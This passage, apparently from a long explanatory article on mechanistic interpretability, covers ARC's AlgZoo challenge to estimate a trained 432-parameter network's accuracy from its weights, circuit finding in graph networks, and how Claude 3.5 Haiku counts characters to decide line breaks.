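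Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. The sequences 1 and 100 both contain an odd number of ones, so the right answers after them are the same whatever follows. If the network already handles one of them well, moving the other's hidden state closer to it will improve the other's answers, because nearby hidden states give similar outputs. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, therefore tends to pull the two together. In a simplified model, two states merge if they agree on all future outputs and

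C < N · G^(n−m).

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, G measures the size of the starting weights, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is a constant that depends on the network's design. Since G is below 1, the right-hand side grows as m grows, so longer sequences merge more easily. More data and smaller starting weights also make merging easier.

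The experiments supported this. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had identical future outputs. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights, accuracy on long sequences jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. The theoretical model leaves out most of what happens in training, including any interaction among more than two states, so it explains the merging better than the whole learning process.

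It also explains why extracted automata can have so many redundant states. Short sequences often don't merge, and some pairs never come close enough to attract each other. The final automaton for parity had far more than two states, but a standard algorithm for merging equivalent states reduced it to two. The MIPS program for the same task needs only one bit, which it flips whenever it reads a 1.

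The theory doesn't carry over neatly to transformers, which don't pass a hidden state through the same function repeatedly. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found merging in the attention patterns but no clear merging in the hidden representations. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) cites MIPS and applies program synthesis to attention.

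### Circuits in graph networks

Another way to automate part of the work is to look for the important connections first and interpret them afterwards. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) did this for graph neural networks, which work on graphs, or sets of nodes joined by links, like towns joined by roads. The network keeps a vector for each node and updates it using the vectors of that node's neighbours.

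One of the networks learned to find shortest distances from a starting node. The textbook method, Bellman–Ford, repeatedly sets each node's distance to the smallest value of (neighbour's distance + length of the link to that neighbour). The network's design already included taking the minimum, so it only had to learn the rest of the step.

To find the circuit, MINAR uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, which is much faster than testing them one by one. It then assembles the highest-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output. It selected 10 of the 18,240 connections. These 10 alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578, and removing them raised the error to almost 22,000.

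This is a good check of the method, but it didn't reveal an unfamiliar algorithm. Earlier theoretical work had predicted that the network would learn Bellman–Ford and that ten parameters would be enough.

A second network produced a surprise. He, Jenne and colleagues trained it to find shortest distances and also to say whether each node was reachable within two steps. They expected the second task to involve breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start one link at a time. The circuit had just 11 connections, and almost all of them belonged to the distance calculation. To decide whether a node was reachable, the network computed

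−0.2927 × (its internal value for the distance) + 2.6463.

The network classifies a node as reachable when the result is positive, which happens when the internal value is below about 9. Unreachable nodes start with a distance of 1,000, so they end up far above this cut-off. The network got every test case right, including those on graphs much larger than the training ones, so its accuracy didn't reveal the shortcut. But the formula implies that the network would misclassify a reachable node at the end of a long enough link.

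The researchers could read this circuit because it was so small and they already knew half of it. When they trained a network on seven graph algorithms at once, the circuits had hundreds of connections. Circuits for related tasks, such as three algorithms that use link lengths, overlapped. This suggests that the network reuses parts, but it doesn't show what steps those parts carry out. The network was also often wrong on some tasks, with only 36 per cent accuracy on depth-first search, so it may not have learned a complete algorithm for every task.

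## A 432-parameter network that has resisted explanation

The unexplained 432-parameter recurrent network stores numbers on a continuous scale, so MIPS can't convert it. It comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny recurrent networks and transformers released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

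ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the sequence 2, 5, 3, 4, the second-largest number is 4, which is in position 4. The input numbers are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Each network has a hidden state of d neurons and, after the last number, gives a score to each of the n positions. It has d input weights, d² weights between hidden neurons and nd output weights. The smallest network discussed here (d = 2, n = 2) has 10 parameters, the next (d = 4, n = 3) has 32 and the largest (d = 16, n = 10) has 432.

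### Explanations as estimates

By ARC's unusual standard, an explanation of a network must yield a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. The estimate should be close to the true accuracy but, unlike a compact proof, it doesn't have to guarantee anything. A crude estimate is that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10 per cent of the time. ARC has two ways of judging better estimates.

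The first compares the estimate's error with the computing power it needs. The baseline is random sampling, which means running the network on random sequences and counting the right answers. For a network with 95.3 per cent accuracy, 10,000 sequences give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Each sequence takes the 432-parameter network roughly 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 sequences take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a moment. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is as accurate with the same amount of arithmetic. It has to do so on average over many similar networks, because an estimate for one network could be right by luck.

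ARC conjectures that this is always possible. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. It says that every network design has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, such that for any tolerance ε the estimator:

- takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output
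- is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. As stated, the principle allows the explanation to contain the answer. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into two parts and requiring the estimator to predict the average output for a random choice of the first part, so a single memorised answer no longer helps.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its main example illustrates the idea. Suppose a simple argument about a network's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 of the inputs we test, out of 2ⁿ. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ because it has found no reason for the network to output 1 on the other inputs.

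This caution is meant to help with rare failures. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling whole runs would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about a million samples each, and multiply the results.

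ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations. An explanation could be as long and incomprehensible as the network, provided an algorithm can turn it into an estimate. This aim differs from describing the network's steps in a way a person can follow, and ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for it.

The second way to judge an estimate is surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. The total is the surprise of any unlikely facts that the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. Training also produces unlikely facts, because it selects one set of weights from a vast number of possibilities. Selecting the best of 1,024 candidates takes 10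 bits of optimisation. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

### Ten parameters and six regions

The 10-parameter network reads two numbers, x and then y, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons, u and v. We can rescale them so that their input weights are +1 and −1 without changing any answer. The update after reading y is then

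- new u = ReLU(y − pu + qv)
- new v = ReLU(−y + ru − sv)

where p and s are positive and at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. Before this update, the hidden state holds only x. If x is positive, u = x and v = 0, and if x is negative, u = 0 and v = −x.

Let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The signs of the output weights give D = Bv − Au, with A and B both positive. The network is right if D is positive when x is larger than y and negative when y is larger. Because each ReLU is either on or off, D follows one of six linear formulas:

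| First number x | Second number y | D |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below px | B(rx − y) |
| Positive | Between px and rx | (Ap + Br)x − (A + B)y |
| Positive | Above rx | A(px − y) |
| Negative | Below qx | B(sx − y) |
| Negative | Between qx and sx | (Aq + Bs)x − (A + B)y |
| Negative | Above sx | A(qx − y) |

The network is always right in four of these regions. In the first row, for example, y < px ≤ x ≤ rx, so x is larger than y and D is positive, as it should be.

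The two middle regions contain the line x = y, where the right answer changes. The network is accurate there only if the coefficients of x and y nearly match, and ARC found that they agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted slightly away from x = y, by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each middle region. Every direction in the plane is equally likely for these inputs, so the error rate is the two slivers' share of a full circle:

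(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

ARC then adds up the surprise:

- 10 bits for the signs of the ten parameters
- 4 bits for checking whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions
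- 22 bits for the two near-matches, at 11 bits each.

Almost no surprise remains about the accuracy, so the total is about 40 bits. (The third item looks redundant, because it follows from the second by the formulas in the table. Without it, the total would be about 36.) ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, because training probably had to push the coefficients in the middle regions together, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

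The analysis also shows how to improve the network. If p, q, r and s all equal 1, the middle regions vanish, u becomes ReLU(y − x) and v becomes ReLU(x − y). With suitable output weights, the network is then always right.

This method is close to brute force because it checks the regions one by one. Two neurons over two steps have 16 conceivable on–off patterns, of which six occur. Sixteen neurons over ten steps have 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, and even though most can't occur, the rest are far too many to check. Checking so many regions would also add far more surprise than the number of bits in the weights, which is an upper limit on the optimisation.

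The 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate, is already too complicated for a satisfying explanation of this kind. ARC found approximate symmetries in its weights, which let one calculation replace several. With two estimates that use different amounts of computing power, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It is less sure that it fully understands this network, but it used the analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

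### Five neurons that track maximums

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could no longer check regions, so it looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. It numbered the sixteen neurons from 0 to 15 and found a group of five that receive almost nothing from the rest. With their weights rounded, they follow these rules, where x is the number the network has just read:

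- new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
- new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)
- new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
- new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)
- new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Here are their values for the first four numbers of a sequence:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is therefore the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive.

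The other three neurons compare the latest number with a maximum. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the latest number and the largest so far. Neuron 6 holds the same gap but leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. ARC calls these leave-one-out maximums. In the last row, the latest number is 4, and neuron 7 is 1 because 5 is one more than 4. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5 and is 0 because 4 is the largest of the remaining numbers. Together, these two values show that 5 is the largest number so far and 4 is the second-largest.

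ARC extended this idea into a network built by hand, which uses 22 hidden neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99 per cent accurate. This shows that the idea works, but the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, so it can't be running an exact copy of ARC's design.

ARC couldn't turn this into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy, for three reasons. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so they don't separate into small groups. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. And the rounded rules are only approximate, with errors that matter more for the more complex neurons.

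The handmade network's accuracy would be a poor estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It is 3.7 percentage points too high, and sampling would typically get that close after about 33 runs. The description of the five neurons suggests how the trained network could get answers right, but doesn't explain why it gets about one sequence in 21 wrong.

ARC posed finding the missing estimate as an open challenge. It expects a solution to combine this search for meaningful neurons with the earlier method of checking regions and exploiting symmetries, and to rely mostly on algorithms. ARC would consider success "a major research breakthrough".

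### What readers found

In the comments on *AlgZoo*, readers got further with individual parts of the network. One looked at neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their values, just before the next number arrives, closely fit a simple formula:

a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0).

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest one appeared. The fit had an R² of 0.992, but nearer 0.95 on some subsets of the data. A leave-one-out maximum is a special case of this formula, because it equals S if the number left out is the largest and M otherwise. So the fit supports ARC's reading of neurons 1, 6 and 7 and adds a fourth neuron. The reader called the analysis far from complete by ARC's standard. It only partly explained how the weights produce the formula, left ten neurons unexamined and didn't show how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

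Another reader, Martin Keane, worked on position. When he set every number except the largest two to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so its errors seem to come from interference by the other eight. Removing neurons nearly always made accuracy fall sharply, so the network appears to use all of them.

Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence. The angle on the spiral encodes a position, and the output weights convert the angle into scores for the ten positions. This resembles the circles in modular addition, though here the angle represents a place in the sequence rather than a number. The main spiral is the same whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Keane found that a smaller offset, about a quarter of the spiral's size, distinguishes the two cases. If the largest number is at position m and the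 second-largest at position s, the offset is f(m) − f(s), so it changes sign when the two swap places. It lowers the score of the largest number's position and raises the score of the second-largest's.

Someone replying in the same discussion asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate, and said he seemed to be getting close. He would have to deduce the correlations from the weights, because he had only observed them while running the network. Observing them this way is a kind of sampling, which can show that they hold on the sequences tried, but not why they hold or how often they fail.

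Keane then made some progress towards this. Once we know which neurons are on at each step, the calculation becomes linear. Keane found that the on–off pattern is quite stable after a large number arrives, so he could combine all the later steps into one matrix for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. When the second-largest number came first, a single direction explained 87 to 93 per cent of the variance in the scores. When the largest came first, it took three directions to explain 94 to 98 per cent. He wasn't sure he had followed the brief. His results describe sequences with two large numbers and zeros elsewhere, but an accuracy estimate would also have to cover the other eight numbers, which seem to cause the errors.

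### Progress up to late 2026

No published estimate for the 432-parameter network appears to have matched sampling. As of 12 November 2026, ARC had announced no solution on its blog. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, gave a talk on the same collection of networks on 31 August 2026. In his abstract for *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, he still says the target "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve".

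The nearest progress concerns untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any samples. It describes each distribution with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances and continues with measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a better estimate.

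For random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the saving grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof requires polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

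Unlike these networks, the one in AlgZoo is trained and recurrent. Training creates structure that the method doesn't look for. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder to analyze, because reusing the same weights at every step can create structure that is very unlikely in a random MLP. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, but this is still far from handling a trained recurrent network.

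The 2026 method for random networks still breaks down as they get deeper, so ARC launched a contest to improve it. The contest starts with networks that have eight hidden layers and offers at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* gives 19 September 2026 as the deadline for the second phase. A winning entry wouldn't explain the 432-parameter network, but ARC hopes to adapt methods for random networks to follow each step of training.

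That plan requires a way to find the structure that training adds and pass it to the estimator. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

### A 2023 challenge with two answers

An earlier contest had no precise standard for judging solutions. In February 2023, Stephen Casper posted two interpretability challenges in which people had to recover a secret labelling rule from a trained network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first, which used an image network. The second used a transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as true or false. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't recover pseudocode for the rule and argued that doing so wasn't tractable, because the network seemed to interpolate from nearby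 pairs rather than run a coherent algorithm. Casper marked the second challenge as solved, with an asterisk.

Another researcher later argued that the network had a coherent algorithm. If we plot the pairs on a grid, with red for true and blue for false, every row follows one of six patterns, such as all blue, or blue then red. The researcher found neurons that colour a row from the left, from the right or all the way across, and proposed that the network combines them into the six patterns. Four neurons, deliberately chosen from 1,024, reproduced 98.7 per cent of the network's labels.

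Casper also found this case compelling, but noted that it didn't explain why the network's mistakes clustered near the curved boundaries between red and blue. The researcher thought the network might locate those boundaries by interpolation, in which case both accounts could be partly right. They also set the weights of a similar transformer by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, but acknowledged that an algorithm could work there without being the one the trained network uses. ARC's 22-neuron network has the same limitation.

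Both answers explained much of what the network got right, but neither fully explained its mistakes. Requiring answers to predict the error rate from the weights would have exposed that gap, though it might also have left the challenge with no solution.

### Whether the standard is too strict

One could reply that ARC's standard is stricter than useful understanding requires. We know approximately what five of the neurons compute, and ARC used that knowledge to build a more accurate network. The Clock account of modular addition was also informative long before anyone tried to derive an accuracy figure from it. For a network this small, sampling gives a good estimate of accuracy almost immediately, so a cleverer method isn't needed.

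The comparison with sampling also depends on the quantity being estimated. The 10-parameter network makes so few errors that sampling needs tens of thousands of runs to measure its error rate, which makes sampling easy to beat. The 432-parameter network makes errors often, so a few dozen runs give a fair estimate. If an explanation fails to match sampling at estimating overall accuracy, that is therefore weak evidence that it would be useless for other purposes, such as predicting which sequences the network will get wrong.

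An explanation could meet ARC's standard even if only an algorithm could read it. Such an explanation might not tell us whether the network had learned a familiar algorithm or a new one.

The argument for the standard is that looser ones are too easy to satisfy. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* values the principle as an attempt to give the field a clear goal in place of phrases such as "complete reverse-engineering". The work on the 432-parameter network produced an R² of 0.992 and a handmade network with 99 per cent accuracy. These results would look like success in many studies, but the work left most of the neurons and all of the errors unexplained. Errors matter most if the purpose is to find rare, dangerous behaviour, because a description of how a network usually works may leave out that behaviour.

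Whether researchers should aim for full understanding of large models is a separate dispute. ARC cares more about estimating rare events than about understanding for its own sake, and says that partial success could have practical benefits. The standard works better as a measure of how complete an explanation is than as a test of whether we understand anything. We can measure completeness by how many random samples an explanation is worth, which is tens of thousands for the 10-parameter network and about 33 for the handmade model of the 432-parameter network.

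## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a mechanism found from its parts

One behaviour of a large model can be easier to explain than everything a small network does. Nobody has fully explained a trained network with 432 parameters, but *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, determines when to start a new line.

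Emails, source code and court rulings often come in lines of limited width. A language model receives only a list of numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and these numbers don't show how many characters a token has. To break lines correctly, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

### Dictionaries of features and attribution graphs

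The main instrument was a dictionary of features. The simplest kind is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy a larger network's activations. It has far more units than the activations have dimensions, but only a few may be active at once. As Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) define it in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, it turns an activation vector x into feature activities z = ReLU(xW) and rebuilds x as zD. Training minimises

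‖x − zD‖² + λR(z),

where R(z) penalises having many active features. Each row of D is one feature's direction, and there are more directions than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis calls for. Nobody has to name the features in advance.

A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can replace the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer version in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

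An attribution graph shows how these features influence one another on a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and error nodes, which stand for whatever the features do not reproduce. The strength of each connection is the activity of the source feature times a weight. Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations, so the influences on a feature add together. They then prune the graph, which removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

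The graphs leave out much of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. In a graph they present as representative, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the input tokens and the rest from error nodes. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for partial explanations, the figure was 80 per cent. The features for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced its MLP outputs with an error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent in the small model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, their findings covered only a small fraction of the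 model's mechanisms.

Fixed attention patterns are a particular problem for line breaking. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at a second "Aunt", a graph with fixed attention patterns shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features. Gurnee and colleagues used this method. Their features came from a crosscoder with ten million features, so the percentages above are only a rough guide to their graphs.

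### Counting the characters

The embeddings encode each token's length, and attention heads in the first two layers use these lengths to count how long the line is so far. At the start of a line, a counting head attends only to the preceding newline token. After a few tokens, it begins shifting attention to recent tokens, so the share still on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens the line has.

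Gurnee and colleagues describe one such head, which attends to the newline for about four tokens while its output points towards counts of 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the newline, its output points towards 40, because the line then has about eight tokens of about five characters each. The output also shifts with the length of recent tokens, towards lower counts if they are short and higher counts if they are long. Other heads do the same at other distances. The summed output of five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

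To see what form the count takes, the team averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions, which contain 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone relying on the probe alone could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model stores the count along a straight line.

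A curve bent through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable points would require very long vectors for the high counts, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The bending also makes some counts that are far apart slightly similar again, an effect Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in which each point attracts its neighbours and repels the rest.

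### Comparing the count with the line width

Newline tokens hold a second count, the width of the line they end, on a similar curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two curves. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and an earlier token's vector by another, and attends most strongly where the two results point the same way. In a boundary head, the matrices rotate the curves so that each count for the current line lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

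A single circle gives a simplified version. Put the count i at angle wi and the width k at angle wk. Rotating the count by wε and taking the dot product gives

cos w(i + ε − k),

which is highest when k − i = ε, or in other words when ε characters remain. This is close to the Clock's scoring step, although the real curves have more dimensions. Before the rotation, the directions for the count and the width never had a cosine similarity above about 0.25. Afterwards, it was close to 1 at the shifted positions.

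A single boundary head isn't precise enough to determine how many characters are left in the line. One head, for instance, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets, and their summed outputs separate all the distances.

### Checking whether the next word fits

Late in its layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining, i, and the length of the likely next token, j, along nearly perpendicular directions. It can therefore add the two vectors without mixing them up, and a flat boundary then separates cases where the next word fits from cases where i − j is negative and the line should end. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round.) The team derived such a boundary from averages and tested it on real text, where it ranked a random line end above a random token elsewhere 91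 per cent of the time.

One test prompt has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". A second version changes the atomic number to 50.

| | Atomic number 13 | Atomic number 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining (i) | 8 | 8 |
| Next word | aluminum | tin |
| Length with its space (j) | 9 | 4 |
| i − j | −1 | 4 |
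| Correct next token | Newline | tin |

In the first version, a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary together activate a third feature, which raises the newline's score and lowers the score of "aluminum".

The model works with estimates of these numbers. After the second layer, probes for the count were typically off by about five characters, and later layers make the estimate more accurate. The limit is also uncertain. The prompt's first line has 49 characters and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so judging by that line, the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. With a limit of 51, "aluminum" would have fit. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

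### Changing the count, and misleading it

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the curve's dimensions to zero in an early layer. This had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. They then changed the count without changing the text, by subtracting the average vector for the true count at the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt and adding the average for a different count. Doing this in the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same kind of swap worked for the characters remaining, where two dimensions were enough.

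A third test examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which record changes to code, the characters @@ mark a place where restarting the count can make sense. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to the @@ instead. If these heads measure lines, inserting @@ into ordinary prose should also disrupt line breaking there.

The model originally gave the newline a probability of 0.79. When the researchers inserted @@ without changing the line's length, the heads attended partly to the @@, and the model's newline prediction broke down. To test whether any odd insertion would do this, they tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction much more, mostly code or separators such as >>, }} and ||. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention also tended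 to change the newline's probability more.

This is strong evidence because the explanation predicted a failure that the team had not used to build it, but it is still only a correlation. The explanation leaves out uncertainty about the count, words made of several tokens, and cases where the model has several plausible next words of different lengths. It also doesn't estimate how often the model breaks a line in the wrong place, which is the kind of estimate ARC asks for.

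### What the researchers supplied

The team first used only probes and activation patching, and made little progress because nobody had thought of the right variables. They trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They also hadn't expected the width to appear only on newline tokens.

The team got those variables from the dictionary, without a template to work from. The dictionary's training makes no reference to lines or characters, but the graph for the aluminum prompt led the team to one feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters and another for current character counts of 35 to 50.

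People did much of the rest, starting with choosing the task. They chose line breaking because the model does it well and it is easy to vary and check. Even this choice could perhaps be automated, since an earlier study clustered a small model's predictions by their gradients and found line breaking among the top 400 clusters.

They also had to identify the features. They read example texts and found dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but couldn't tell them apart until they wrapped text at known widths and measured each feature's activity at each character count. This step was top-down, in a mostly bottom-up study, because it assumed that the count matters.

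The researchers also came up with the geometric reading themselves. They noticed that neighbouring count features were often active together at different strengths, which suggested positions on a curve. One member of the team, Chris Olah, had already predicted rippled curves of this kind, and another researcher had then found them in a vision model, so the team had a rough template. The reading also helped them correctly predict, after finding one boundary head, that there would be others.

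None of the experiments depends on the comparison with the brain, which involves place cells and boundary cells. Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and boundary cells fire at particular distances from a wall. The count features resemble place cells along a track, and they cover wider ranges at higher counts, much as animals perceive larger numbers less precisely. The description is reasonable, though the team accepts that the analogies are imperfect.

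### Why the list of features was longer

Ten features cover the character count, and other families of features cover the line width, the characters remaining and the decision to break. Each feature covers only part of a range. For example, two count features active at the end of the aluminum prompt cover about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. Describing a boundary head with these features requires a weight for every pairing of a count feature with a width feature. With ten of each, that would be a hundred weights, whereas the geometric description has one rotation.

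Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax". Neither description is wrong. The ten features reproduce the 150 average vectors closely but with slight kinks, much as short straight pieces can approximate a curve.

A dictionary could give each stretch of a curve its own feature, or it could use fewer features that together span the curve's dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries usually fall between the two, splitting some stretches more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant features. The line-breaking features were more regular, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the count in much the same way, although some features also depended on the line width.

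This is a problem for automatic interpretation, in which a language model labels each feature from the texts that activate it. A feature that covers one stretch of a curve is hard to interpret by itself, so its label is likely to be vague or wrong. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that automatic labels for position features often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in counting. An automatic method could therefore list the parts accurately, and someone would still have to notice that they form one curve.

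Bhalla and colleagues have tried to automate that step. Their method groups features by how often they are active together and how often one excludes the other. It recovered curves they already knew about from labelled data and found new ones. They consider it unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing, but they think it is the best option until better dictionaries exist. Someone must still work out what a position on each curve represents.

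### The same curve in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so outside researchers have looked for the mechanism in open models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters. GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7 per cent of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so the training data probably matters more than size. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe recovered the character count with an R² of 0.79, and three dimensions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the averages. The count was clearest in the first two layers in Claude, but T-Tech always found it clearest in later layers.

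T-Tech ran no interventions, so these results show that the count is present but not that the models use it. In three of the stronger models, the curve made one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the test's line length. Principal component analysis can turn almost any smooth sequence into waves that match the sequence's length, so the turns may partly reflect the range of counts that T-Tech chose.

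Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran the missing interventions on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the curve's three main dimensions sharply increased the line-breaking error, but removing three random dimensions did not. They then trained the model to place its counts on an ideal helix, without training it on where lines should end. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

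They describe this as support for the original account, but when they copied the tidier helix alone into the untrained model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the training caused. The model needs the curve to break lines, but imperfections in the curve don't seem to explain most of its mistakes.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), two of whom also worked on the original study, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given length. They found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. When the model instead had to continue strings of equal length, the same heads compared position and target length on aligned curves, as in Claude.

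They then searched for other uses of these heads without choosing the tasks in advance. They built probes from the heads' outputs, ran them on 10,000 text samples and a set of chat conversations, and had a language model label the passages that produced the strongest responses. The heads were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. The researchers hand-picked these examples from the results, so the examples show that the mechanism has varied uses but not how much of the heads' activity is counting down.

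## Addition in language models, where the expected algorithm was the wrong one

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, adds months as ordinary numbers. To work out which month is six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Researchers had reason to expect it to add months on a circle, as a clock adds hours, because it stores the months on one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for comparison, does use the curve on which it stores its character count to break lines.

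The model computes 6 + 8 here with neurons it also uses for ordinary sums. Earlier teams had studied how language models do ordinary sums and arrived at three accounts that sound quite different.

### Many narrow rules

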